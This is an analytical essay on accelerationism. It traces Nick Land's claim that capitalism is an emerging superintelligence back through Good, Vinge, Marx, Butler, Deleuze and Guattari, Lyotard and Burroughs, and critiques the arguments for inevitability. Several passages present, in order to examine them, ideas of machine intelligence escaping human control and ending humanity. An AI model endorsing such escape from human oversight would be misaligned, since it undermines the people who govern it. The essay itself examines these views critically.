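# Accelerationism and the claim that superintelligence is inevitable

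## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Accelerationism is the view that capitalism and technology form one self-reinforcing process, and that this process should intensify, or will do so whatever anyone does. Its best-known exponent is the British philosopher Nick Land, who thinks the process ends in superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Land set out the idea in spring 1994 in "Meltdown", a conference talk at the University of Warwick, where he taught. Few people at the time had any idea what he was talking about, according to a New Yorker profile that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

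Land's *Meltdown* tells a story that begins in the Renaissance, when ocean trade and new habits of calculation started to reinforce each other. In this story, commerce and machinery have escalated together ever since, breaking up empires and customs, and markets eventually start to manufacture intelligence. Governments grow paranoid and try to regain control. They fail, and humanity does not survive: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

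Land dated the approach to meltdown, listing thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before, so any further thresholds would approach 2012 but never pass it. No meltdown came in 2012, but it isn't clear that Land meant the dates as a serious prediction, since the text is closer to science fiction than to a philosophy paper and he may have picked them for their pattern.

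Since the late 2010s, neo-Nazis and other white supremacists have also used the word "accelerationism" for something quite different, a terrorist strategy of murdering people, sabotaging power grids and inflaming social conflict in the hope that society will collapse and a white ethnostate will replace it. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to accelerationism. Several analysts suspect that the word reached these circles through the online far right, where Land had readers by then, so the two uses probably share some history. They otherwise have little in common, since Land's thesis is about what markets and machines do over centuries, while the terrorists mean deliberate acts by a few armed people. In *The no-human future* (QOSHE, 2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê objects that terrorists and "tech bros" alike treat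 accelerationism as a weapon, when Land had glimpsed something much darker.

### Negative and positive feedback

Land's story depends on the distinction between negative and positive feedback, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In negative feedback, the response to a change counteracts it. Suppose a room should be at 20 degrees but is 4 degrees too warm. If a thermostat removes half of the error at each step, the error falls from 4 degrees to 2, 1 and then 0.5, and continues towards zero. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that it adds half of the error at each step, the error grows from 4 degrees to 6, 9 and then 13.5, and after ten steps the room is about 231 degrees too warm.

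The two cases differ only in the sign of the feedback. If *d* is the deviation and *c* is the fraction of it fed back at each step, the next deviation is *d* + *cd*. The deviation shrinks toward zero when *c* = −0.5 and grows without limit when *c* = +0.5.

A process that feeds on itself grows without limit only in theory. No real room gets 231 degrees too warm, because the heater has a maximum output and something would eventually melt. A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker howls only as loudly as the amplifier allows, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. Such growth often follows a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Land says that his thresholds follow a logistic curve, which is odd, because a logistic curve levels off and his dates get closer and closer together. So we can infer very little about where a process stops from the fact that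 it feeds on itself.

Land adopted the engineers' distinction and gave it a political meaning. In a passage from his collected writings that synthetic zerø's *Fanged Noumena* (2019) reproduces, he associates negative feedback with equilibrium and settled order, and positive feedback with escape from both. He writes that positive feedback results in deterritorialization, a word he borrowed from the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari for the loosening of people, goods and meanings from the codes and places that held them. So when Land describes capitalism as a runaway, he means that it both grows and dissolves families, nations and trades. In "Meltdown", the thermostat's role is played by what he calls the Human Security System, which includes states and all the smaller authorities that govern people's lives.

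### The intelligence explosion

Engineers had their own account of a runaway process well before 1994. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) began by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

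"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's argument establishes a loop, but the gains from a loop can shrink. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine builds a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this. Whether they shrink depends on how hard intelligence is to improve, which nobody can work out from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written at length about self-improving minds, notes that many people have questioned Good's confidence on this point, and he treats the rate of growth as an open problem.

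The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) presented the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, a year before Land's talk. Vinge argued that most animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. They would also build more intelligent machines, taking less time with each generation. Vinge called this the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world no longer apply. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

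Vinge based that window mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had thought that hardware would match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work, and there might never be a runaway.

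Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts of a singularity all include acceleration, superintelligence, and a discontinuity in human history. Someone can accept some of these without accepting the others. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think that this step would matter more than earlier increases in complexity, such as the emergence of life.

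Land's references in "Meltdown" include K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, but nothing by Good or Vinge. Vinge also discusses Drexler, so he and Land had at least one source in common.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who finds the runaway plausible still has several different things to decide, and writing on this subject slides easily from one to another.

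- The forecast: people will probably build superintelligence, within some stated time.
- The inevitability claim: superintelligence will come whatever people choose.
- The immanence claim: superintelligence is already at work in history, as the process that is producing it.
- The endorsement: the arrival of superintelligence is good, or people ought to help it along.

Good forecast and endorsed an ultraintelligent machine without claiming that it was inevitable. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which leaves room for failure. He also told people that their survival depends on building it early, which would have little point if they could not affect the date. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a more recent example of endorsement without inevitability. He calls for deliberate effort to "ensure" that the upward spiral of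 technology and capital continues, which would be unnecessary if the spiral could not stop.

Vinge did claim inevitability, but without the immanence claim. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it merely guarantees that someone else will get it first. This argument depends on competitors who cannot trust one another to hold back, not on a future intelligence that influences the present. Vinge did not welcome what he expected. He counted human extinction among the possible results, doubted that it was the scariest, and admitted that he might be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away.

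Land later gave a different reason for inevitability. In his 2017 essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he says the problem looks like a "brake failure". Events speed up, leaving less time to decide about them, and by the time a society begins to discuss acceleration it is too late to do anything. Vinge argues that governments can act but that it does them no good, whereas Land argues that they can no longer act in time. A treaty that rivals could verify would therefore weaken Vinge's argument, while a government that moved quickly would weaken Land's.

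A person can accept that superintelligence must arrive and still think its character is undecided. Vinge compared humanity to the small thing that triggers an avalanche, and thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, expected an intelligence explosion at some unknown date and wanted to make its consequences good. It pointed out that there would be no reason to intervene if the outcome were predetermined.

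The critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay comes close to accepting the immanence claim while rejecting the endorsement, in an essay that Land quotes in order to attack it. Csicsery-Ronay describes a "futuristic flu", in which a later time infects the present and copies itself there, and he condemns it as a weapon of "bio-psychic violence". His infection comes from the future in general rather than from a superintelligence, but a person could take the same attitude to the full immanence claim without contradiction. In "Meltdown", Land describes the process as a parasite that escalates as it spreads, and a reader could fully accept that description and still look for a way to stop it.

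The forecast is the only one of the four with a date. Good's deadline, the end of the twentieth century, passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's is 2030. A missed date is evidence against a forecast, but it is much weaker evidence against the inevitability claim, because its defenders can always answer that superintelligence will come later than predicted.

### Immanence and teleology

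The immanence claim is strange and sets Land apart from Good and Vinge. In 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, mankind. Taken literally, this is time travel, but it can also be interpreted using two old philosophical terms.

Something is immanent in a process if it works through the process's own parts rather than acting on it from outside. The price of fish at an auction is immanent in the bidding because it comes from what the buyers offer, whereas a price that a ministry fixes in advance is not. Teleology is explanation by an end, or goal. "She put the kettle on to make tea" explains an action by something that has not happened yet, while "the kettle boiled because the stove was on" explains an event by an earlier cause.

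The immanence claim needs both teleology and immanence. Without teleology, the claim is only that capitalism causes superintelligence. Rain and rivers cause canyons, but nobody thinks the Grand Canyon was already at work in the first rainstorm. If the end were not immanent, it would lie outside history, in the mind of a god or a planner who steers events towards the machine. Superintelligence would then be somebody's project and would play no part in its own making. Land wants an end that shapes the process yet consists only of the trade, investment and engineering that make up that process.

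"Meltdown" uses the word "teleonomy" for something like this. Biologists use the term for behaviour that looks purposeful although nobody planned the purpose, such as the growth of an embryo. Land applies it to capital, writing that capital's function and its formation are inseparable and together make up a teleonomy. He also uses "immanent" in the text, once in connection with machine intelligence, where he writes that nanotechnology dissolves matter into singularities that are immanent to the intelligence emerging from them. But that remark is about molecular machines, and he does not explicitly say that superintelligence is immanent in the history of capitalism, so the immanence claim as stated above is a reconstruction of what his images imply.

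Cybernetics supports part of Land's claim by showing that something without a mind can appear to pursue an end. A thermostat does this, and its end is the temperature set on the dial. But a thermostat works by negative feedback, and Land's capitalism runs on positive feedback. The sequence 4, 6, 9, 13.5 keeps rising, but nothing in it makes 231 degrees, or any other number, the purpose of the heating. So even if the runaway process does end in superintelligence, that might simply be the last thing to happen rather than the purpose of the process. Land's answer is that capital already does some of what an intelligence does, an argument he assembled largely from other people's books.

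## Sources in Marx, Burroughs and French philosophy, 1858–1978

Accelerationists trace their ideas about machines and capital to Karl Marx, the Victorian satirist Samuel Butler and a few French philosophers of the 1970s. Their ideas about language come mostly from the American novelist William S. Burroughs. Of these writers, only Butler seems to have had superintelligence in mind, and it's hard to tell how serious he was.

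### Marx's automatic factory

In February 1858 Marx was writing the notebooks published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*. A passage in them about factories is now known as the "Fragment on Machines". *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the passage, credits Renato Solmi with coining the title for an Italian translation in 1964. It calls the title regrettable because Marx's point was that separate machines and tools were giving way to a single automatic system.

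Marx's *Grundrisse* (1993 edition) describes a system of machinery as an automaton, a moving power that moves itself. It has both mechanical and intellectual organs, and the workers are only its "conscious linkages". A carpenter using a saw decides where to cut, but workers in a cotton mill join the threads that snap while a steam engine drives hundreds of spindles through shafts and belts. Marx adds that the workers no longer hold production together. The machinery does, and it confronts each of them as a "mighty organism".

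In Marx's account, capital gets to this point through the division of labour, which reduces skilled work to more and more mechanical motions until a mechanism can perform them. The skill then passes to capital in the form of a machine, and the worker's ability to work is worth less. Marx thinks this is why workers fought against machinery.

Marx described a process with a unity of its own, in which people serve as components. But the workers are its conscious parts, so the process has no mind apart from theirs. The machinery is the past labour of other people, which an owner now sets over today's workers. A factory that thinks for itself would need something other than workers as its conscious parts, which Marx doesn't propose.

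As automation advances, Marx writes, the human being steps to the side of production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on hours of labour than on science and the knowledge a society shares, which Marx called, in English, the "general intellect". *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* links the phrase to the March of Intellect, a British enthusiasm for mass education in the 1820s, and to the utopian socialist William Thompson. Thompson had warned that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines separated it from them, but Marx thought the same knowledge would weaken capital's hold. He also argued that machinery would stay useful if it stopped being capital, so a society could keep its factories without their capitalist owners.

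Accelerationists also like a remark from the third volume of *Capital*, that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself". The argument behind it concerns the rate of profit, which Marx defined as

*s* / (*c* + *v*),

where *s* is the surplus that workers produce beyond their wages, *c* is spending on machines and materials, and *v* is spending on wages. Suppose *c*, *v* and *s* are all 100. The rate of profit is then 100/200, or 50 per cent. If the owners mechanise until *c* is 400, and wages and surplus stay where they were, the rate falls to 100/500, or 20 per cent. Each owner has a reason to mechanise, because the first to do so can undersell the others, but once they have all done it they are all worse off. Marx says that capital overcomes such barriers only by means that set them up again on a larger scale.

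The calculation relies on his assumption that only living labour adds new value, which most economists reject. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio also proved in 1961 that, if real wages stay the same, a technique that firms adopt because it cuts their costs cannot lower the general rate of profit. In Marx's account, the obstacle grows along with the capital, so even if he was right, he was not describing a simple runaway process.

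### Butler's successors

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who was then in his twenties. Butler praised his generation's mechanical improvements and traced mechanical life back to its earliest forms, the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. To Butler, machines seemed to be developing from simple forms as animals had, but much faster. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and expected the machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs.

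Butler then proposed that humanity should immediately destroy every machine. If this was already impossible, he added, that proved our servitude had begun. This is an early and weak version of the inevitability claim. People may be able to give up their machines but unwilling to do so. And even if nobody could live without steam engines, it wouldn't follow that steam engines will ever think.

In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler answered the obvious objection that machines don't breed. Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that the novel reworks the letter in a chapter called "The Book of the Machines". Butler wrote that red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People could do for machines what bees do for clover. This is a fair reply, but it makes the machines' future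 depend on people, and engineers, unlike bees, can choose to redesign an engine or refuse to build it.

In *darwin among the machines*, Joost Rekveld calls Butler's letter the first text he knows of that describes technological progress as people working on their evolutionary successors. He questions parts of the idea, starting with the assumption that humans rule the planet now.

### Capitalism in *Anti-Oedipus*

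Deleuze and Guattari (1972) discuss Butler's clover admiringly in *Anti-Oedipus* because it suited their view that living things and machines are both assemblies of parts that work together. Gilles Deleuze taught philosophy and Félix Guattari worked at a psychiatric clinic. They wanted to know how people come to desire arrangements that leave them powerless, and thought psychoanalysts were wrong to look for the answer in the family. In their view, desire runs through the whole economy, in flows of money, goods and labour.

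Deleuze and Guattari argue that earlier societies put these flows under codes. A code determines what kind of thing something is and what people may exchange it for. Anthropologists in the 1950s described such a system among the Tiv of Nigeria. The Tiv exchanged food for food, while cloth and brass rods belonged to a separate, more prestigious circuit, and rights over women and children formed a third. Money dissolves the code by putting a price on everything. Deleuze and Guattari call this decoding, meaning mainly that the code stops binding anyone. Deterritorialization is the loosening that goes with it. When a landlord fences the common and drives the peasants off, they lose their land and their customary duties together, and are free to sell their labour to anyone who will hire them.

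On this account, capitalism began when many such workers met people who had money to invest in production. The meeting need not have happened. Rome had private property, great fortunes, production for sale and dispossessed producers, but it developed a slave economy. Deleuze and Guattari conclude that the only universal history is "the history of contingency". This is a difficulty for accelerationists who borrow their vocabulary to argue that superintelligence is inevitable. Perhaps capitalism started by chance and then became unstoppable, but that claim needs a separate argument, which *Anti-Oedipus* doesn't contain.

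Deleuze and Guattari also don't think that technology drives the process. "It is not machines that have created capitalism, but capitalism that creates machines," they write. They qualify this by adding that a firm adopts an invention only when it expects to make more money that way, so inventions usually come into use later than science would allow. They depart from Marx by holding that automation yields a surplus of its own, which they call "machinic surplus value", a step towards an economy that could run without people. But they add that the surplus from human labour remains decisive, even in highly industrialised sectors.

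Deleuze and Guattari argue that capitalism replaces codes with an axiomatic, a set of rules that deal only in quantities and to which another can always be added. When workers organise, capitalism adds an axiom for wages and unions, and profits continue alongside the higher pay. The state is also part of this system and regulates its runaway growth from within. It absorbs output that nobody would otherwise buy, above all through military spending, and they remark that it took a war to accomplish what the New Deal had failed to do. In "Meltdown", by contrast, Land treats government as part of a security system that capital has to escape.

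Deleuze and Guattari quote Marx's remark about the barrier but change its meaning. Marx thought the barriers come back larger each time, whereas Deleuze and Guattari think capital never reaches its limit because it keeps moving the limit further off. They argue that wages and investment finance are two kinds of money with no common measure, so nobody can compute the rate of profit that is supposed to fall. This isn't convincing, since a company can pay wages from the same account that receives its loans. Their claim to an "indispensable incompetence" in economics doesn't help the argument. They might still be right that capitalism keeps moving its limits, since it has survived many crises, but surviving so far doesn't show that it has no external limit.

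### "Accelerate the process"

The passage of the book that accelerationists quote most comes at the end of this discussion. Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary, and whether any is. The economist Samir Amin had advised Third World countries to withdraw from the world market, but Deleuze and Guattari dismiss this as a revival of the fascist "economic solution". They ask whether it might be better to go further in "the movement of the market, of decoding and deterritorialization". Perhaps, they suggest, the flows are not yet decoded enough, in which case the thing to do is "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. They finish by saying that "we haven't seen anything yet".

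Obsolete Capitalism (2015), in *Heart of Darkness or locus classicus of accelerationism?*, traces the phrase to "The Strong of the Future", a note Nietzsche wrote in 1887. Nietzsche says there that the levelling of Europeans into a uniform type is a great process which nobody can stop, and that one should even hasten it because it prepares the ground for a stronger kind of person. Obsolete Capitalism's later text, *The strong of the future*, claims that this source opens the way to a definitive interpretation of Deleuze and Guattari's passage, which the Deleuze scholar Christian Kerslake had found "difficult to comprehend". That seems too hopeful, because Nietzsche wanted to speed up the levelling of human beings, which is different from the decoding of flows. The source of the phrase therefore doesn't tell us what Deleuze and Guattari wanted to speed up.

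There is some support for reading Deleuze and Guattari as recommending more capitalism, because they do mention the market. But a few pages later they write that it would be "a serious error" to treat capitalist flows and schizophrenic flows as identical. By schizophrenia they mean a process in which desire escapes every code, not a hospital patient's condition. They say capitalism releases, or decodes, flows and at the same time binds them again with its axioms, and that the two operations can't be separated even as successive phases. In their account, capitalism functions only if it holds back its own deepest tendency. So if a government freed every market tomorrow, the result by that account would be more decoding and more binding. They seem to want the decoding without the binding, and they don't explain how anyone would get it.

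Deleuze and Guattari became more careful in A Thousand Plateaus (1980), the sequel to Anti-Oedipus. They advise a person to loosen the hold of the organism, fixed meanings and the self gradually, with a very fine file and not a sledgehammer. They think staying organised is better than bringing these structures down in a suicidal collapse, after which they return heavier than before. They advise the reader to keep a small plot of ground and experiment from there. The advice is mainly about persons, but they see the same danger in money, armies and states, and they mention inflation as an example of cancerous growth.

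### Lyotard and the enjoyment of capital

In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), published two years after *Anti-Oedipus*, the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard asks what Marx got out of writing *Capital*, and answers by splitting him into two characters. "Little Girl Marx" is offended by capitalism and longs for a reconciled society. The bearded prosecutor is supposed to build her case against the capitalist, but he is so fascinated by the accused that he never finishes it. Lyotard cites Marx's letters as evidence. In 1865 Marx told Friedrich Engels, who was pressing him, that he would have nothing printed until he had the whole work in front of him. In November 1871, after refugees from the Paris Commune had fled to London, Marx complained to his Russian translator that duty was keeping him from theoretical study, which he found more attractive.

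Lyotard thinks capital works by the same kind of postponement, because it reinvests instead of consuming, so production matters more than the product. One of his headings is "There Is No Subversive Region". If a critic as determined as Marx shares the pleasures of the system he condemns, nobody is entirely outside it.

Lyotard said the same of the workers. In a passage that a Goodreads reviewer quotes and calls infamous, he wrote that the English unemployed did not take jobs to survive, but enjoyed the exhaustion of the mines, foundries and factories. He gives no good reason to believe this of people whose alternative was hunger. Some may have taken a grim pride in the work and also needed the wages. According to an essay published by Urbanomic, the book lost Lyotard many Marxist friends, and he later called it his "evil book".

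Accelerationists can take from Lyotard the suspicion that people who say they want to stop capitalism are enjoying it. That would make resistance harder but not impossible, since people do give up things they enjoy. Lyotard had already objected to endorsing capitalism in response. He wrote that if we decide movement is good and fixity is bad, we have only founded another religion with the signs reversed.

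### Burroughs and the word virus

Deleuze and Guattari called capitalism "profoundly illiterate" because they associated writing with ancient empires and thought electronic media could do without it. They described the computer as "a machine for instantaneous and generalized decoding". Burroughs, who was developing his own theory in the same years, believed the written word was still dominant. Gontarski (2020) finds very few direct contacts between Burroughs and continental philosophy, but says he developed parallel ideas that Deleuze and Michel Foucault recognised. The main contact was the Schizo-Culture conference at Columbia University in 1975.

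Burroughs had been saying for more than a decade that language is a parasite. He used the idea in *The Ticket That Exploded*, a novel about mind control that first appeared in 1962 and came out in the United States in 1967. In it he suggests that the word may once have been a healthy nerve cell but is now an organism that invades the nervous system. As a test, he says that if you try to stop the voice in your head for ten seconds, you will meet something that resists and forces you to talk. Most people will fail, but it's also hard to go ten seconds without noticing any sounds. Inner speech is difficult to switch off, but that doesn't show that it belongs to another organism.

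Burroughs (1971) gives the fullest version of the theory in *Electronic Revolution*. RealityStudio, a website devoted to him, dates the first edition to August 1971, while ELMCIP's entry for the book gives 1970. The opening essay in current editions refers to the Watergate tape recorders, which the public first heard of in 1973, so Burroughs must have added or rewritten that part later.

In this essay, the written word is what copies itself. Burroughs starts from an idea of Alfred Korzybski, the founder of a school called General Semantics, that man is "the time binding animal". A wise old rat may know a lot about traps and poison, but it cannot write a textbook on them for rats that aren't born yet. Writing carries information to people the writer will never meet. Burroughs then claims that speech as we know it came after writing, and that the written word was "literally a virus" that made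 the spoken word possible.

The host is the human being, including the body. Burroughs says apes cannot talk partly because their throats have the wrong structure. He attributes the next step of the argument to a Doktor Kurt Unruh von Steinplatz, whom he almost certainly invented. In this account, an ancient viral illness altered the throats of some apes and threw them into a sexual frenzy. The dying males impregnated the females, some of whom survived to give birth, and the offspring inherited the new throat, so the virus had produced a species that could host it. Burroughs adds that the virus took an especially deadly form in white people, perhaps because of radiation, and that it might become a killer again. He supports this with the story of the Garden of Eden, which he calls a white myth.

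Burroughs explains why nobody notices the virus by quoting a real virology textbook. A virus depends on the cells it lives in, so killing them harms the virus too. According to the textbook, the ideal situation for a virus would be to copy itself without disturbing the cell at all. Such a virus might go undetected, or be detected but not recognised as a virus. "I suggest that the word is just such a virus," Burroughs writes. He says it has reached a stable symbiosis with its host, who regards it as a useful part of himself.

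This last step is a mistake. A perfectly adapted virus would go unnoticed, but many things aren't recognized as viruses because they aren't viruses. If harmlessness and invisibility both count as signs of success, no observation could count against the theory. The claim about writing, by contrast, can be tested, and it is false. People have been writing for a little over five thousand years, and many societies have had fully developed languages without writing.

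A more modest version of the theory survives these objections. People do spread phrases by repeating them, and a phrase can spread widely without doing its speakers any good, as an advertising jingle can. In this version, the thing that copies itself is a pattern. It needs people in order to be copied and, like a flu virus, has no intelligence.

### Cut-ups as a counter-weapon

Burroughs wanted to get rid of the parasite, or at least loosen its grip. In 1959 his friend, the painter Brion Gysin, had shown him the cut-up, a technique of slicing through a page of print and rearranging the pieces. In its simplest form, you cut a page into quarters and swap them around, so that a line might begin in a weather report and end in a court verdict. RealityStudio's *Predicting a Pandemic* lists Shakespeare, newspapers and science journals among the material Burroughs cut up. *The Ticket That Exploded*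 is the second of three novels he composed partly this way.

The cut-up is based on the idea that language controls people through sequence. One word leads to the next by habit, and a reader who follows the sentence ends up thinking the thought. In *Shift Linguals*, Hanuszkiewicz describes the cut-up as an insurrection against structures of meaning that reproduce themselves because we follow the rules of language. Chance breaks the sequence. Neither the writer nor the original author chose what comes after the cut, so both have to look at words they would otherwise have passed over.

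It is doubtful that the cut-up cures anything. It still consists of words, and a publisher prints thousands of copies of it. Burroughs also rearranged passages from one book and reused them in the next. Influenza viruses exchange genetic material too, which produces some of the most dangerous strains. If language is a virus, as Burroughs proposed, a cut-up might be as likely to create new variants as to kill the old one.

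Burroughs seems to have realised that the technique could work in either direction. A summary of the second part of his *The Electronic Revolution* (2005 edition) describes how someone with a tape recorder could cut up voices to produce false news broadcasts or garbled political speeches, which could cause confusion and even give psychic control over individuals. McDonald argues that Burroughs wrote above all about language, which he considered the most suppressive and potentially the most subversive of social weapons. In these texts, it is a person who uses that weapon, whether to suppress or to subvert.

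### Why control needs opposition

In a 1976 column on "the Limits of Control" for the magazine *Crawdaddy*, Burroughs asked how far such control could go. He returned to the subject in a 1978 essay called "The Limits of Control". That year he also spoke at the Nova Convention, a tribute to him by the organiser of the Schizo-Culture conference.

In the column, Burroughs says that words are still the principal instruments of control, because suggestions and orders are words. He then imagines a system that implants electrodes in the brain of every future worker at birth. The controllers press buttons to make the workers carry out their tasks, and they need no police because rebellion is neurologically impossible. Burroughs says that these controllers no longer control the workers but use them, as one uses a tape recorder. He argues that control requires someone who could resist or who goes along,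 so it could not be complete and still be control.

The distinction between controlling workers and merely using them may only be a point about the word "control", and it would hardly matter to the owners of the electrodes. Burroughs also needs to show that complete control makes a system weaker, and he tries to do so with the ancient Maya. He says Mayan priests ruled an illiterate people through a sacred calendar so successfully that they needed no army, and therefore had none when invaders came. He also says one person could have brought down the whole system by tampering with the calendar. The history is wrong, because Mayan inscriptions record frequent wars between neighbouring cities. The general principle, that a system loses abilities it never has to use, is more plausible, though it surely has exceptions.

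The column's best passage describes a lifeboat on which two armed men have seized the food and water and force the other eight people to row. If the rowers ever get the guns, their best move is to kill the two men at once, and the two men know it. Having taken control, they have to keep it to stay alive. Like Vinge's competing governments, they are driven by fear of losing their position. Their control perpetuates itself without anybody planning it, but it ends when the rowers take the guns. Burroughs did not think that control was winning. Flavorwire's *What Is Schizo-Culture?* quotes his claim in "The Limits of Control" that an unprecedented cultural revolution had taken place in America over the previous thirty years and had spread around the world.

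### What later readers changed

Marx, Deleuze and Guattari, and Burroughs all describe systems that depend on something they tend to destroy or suppress. In Marx, capital replaces the labour that produces its profit. Capitalism in *Anti-Oedipus* depends on flows that it has to hold back, and the controllers in Burroughs's column need the resistance they are trying to eliminate. Each system therefore has an internal limit. A reader who wants to get from these texts to a process that ends in superintelligence has to add machine intelligence and either remove the limit or show that machines overcome it.

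The 2014 anthology *#Accelerate* begins with Marx and Butler, as Obsolete Capitalism points out, followed by the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov and the American economist Thorstein Veblen. The order makes Marx look like the founder of a tradition he might not have recognised. Italian Marxists in the 1960s had read the same pages of Marx on machinery as a text about workers' power. Land made the largest change, since in his version capital itself becomes the intelligence and the workers no longer have a role.

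Of these sources, Butler needed the least alteration to fit accelerationism. Urbanomic's *Samuel Butler* says he concluded that the next step in evolution would be "Artificial Intelligence", a term that dates from the 1950s. George Dyson had already used Butler's title for a 1997 book about the evolution of what he called global intelligence. Both omit much of Butler's humour. Butler also called for the machines to be destroyed, which makes him an odd predecessor for people who want to build them.

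Readers who found accelerationism in Burroughs had to supply almost all of it themselves. He described language as a virus that has no goal beyond its own survival and builds only a throat capable of speech. Burroughs himself was looking for a way to be silent, but the Warwick group later made him a character in its fiction, and some recent readers treat large language models as a new host for the virus.

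Land took the advice to accelerate from *Anti-Oedipus* but dropped most of the questions that came with it. According to *Deleuze and Guattari*, an online essay on his use of the book, he also found there the idea that "nothing has ever died of its own internal contradictions". Marx had hoped that capitalism would die that way. If it won't, an internal obstacle is no reason to expect it to stop, and Land could treat each crisis as another stage in its growth.

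## Land's argument that capitalism is an artificial intelligence, 1992–1995

Land worked out the argument in "Circuitries", "Machinic Desire", "Meltdown" and "Cyberpositive", the last written with the British philosopher Sadie Plant. According to the list of first publications in synthetic zerø's copy of *Fanged Noumena*, the journal *Pli* printed "Circuitries" in 1992 and *Textual Practice* printed "Machinic Desire" in 1993. Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk in May 1994, and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which he and Plant founded at Warwick in 1995, printed it in 1997. Vincent Lê, in an *Aeon* essay reposted by QOSHE, instead dates it to 1995, which matches neither event, though copies may have circulated in between. Plant and Land first presented "Cyberpositive" at a symposium on drug culture in 1992 and published it in 1994. Land had therefore called capitalism an invasion from the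 future, in "Machinic Desire", two years before the research unit was founded.

### The argument in four steps

Land never set the argument out in order. "Machinic Desire" opens with the scene in the film *Blade Runner* in which a replicant, an artificial human, shoots the man who is testing him, and much of what follows is just as cinematic. But the four texts do contain an argument, and in plain words it goes like this:

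1. Markets process information. This is an economic claim. Calling the processing "intelligence" adds a definition.
2. Markets reward whatever expands them. This is also an economic claim, though "reward" is a metaphor.
3. Machines that process information expand markets most. This is an economic claim about technology, and evidence could refute it.
4. So the market process selects for machine intelligence and sheds human control. This is the conclusion, and "selects" and "sheds" are metaphors until someone supplies a mechanism.

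The claim about information is the least controversial. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the standard example in 1945. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without knowing why. In "Machinic Desire", Land goes further and calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of production. He compares abolishing them to removing a worker's cerebral cortex to cure him of false consciousness. He was writing two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and central planning had gone badly. But its failure only shows that markets do something useful with information, which is too weak a test of intelligence because a thermostat would also meet it.

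Markets expand through a process similar to compound interest, which nobody has to intend. Suppose two owners each have 100 and earn 10 per cent a year, and one spends the profit while the other reinvests it. After 25 years the spender still has 100 and the investor has about 1,083, so most of the capital belongs to the person who wanted it to grow. This is also why Land calls greed an obsolete psychological category. A tycoon trying to double ten billion dollars can hardly need the money, and Land describes him as a servo-mechanism, a part that automatically keeps a machine on course. But plenty of people get rich by keeping markets small. Cartels restrict output, and manufacturers lobby for tariffs to keep foreign goods out. So the claim that markets expand themselves holds for reinvestment but not for profit in general.

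Land's argument depends mostly on his claim about machines. In "Meltdown", he says that commerce treats technology as a substitute for human activity, which it records as wages. Marx described the same pressure, in which the first firm to mechanise can undersell the rest. Land also mentions increasing returns and lock-in, which economists were applying to computing at the time. A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and the more people use it, the harder it is for any of them to switch. This is a decent reason to expect computing to grow faster than hairdressing. But firms pay for whatever does the job cheaply, and often that isn't intelligent, as with the steel shipping container, which did an enormous amount for world trade.

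A critic in e-flux's *Escape Velocities* complained that capitalism was no longer producing the kind of innovation Land had described. It was making slightly better gadgets for individual consumers, when Land had expected it to dissolve the individual altogether. The complaint was fair in the early smartphone years but is much less so now. According to the New Yorker profile that Kritik Bakis reposted, building AI accounted for almost 40 per cent of American economic growth as of 2025, which is roughly what one would expect from Land's claim. But spending on data centres counts towards growth before they bring in any revenue, so the figure is better evidence of what investors expect than of what the machines can do.

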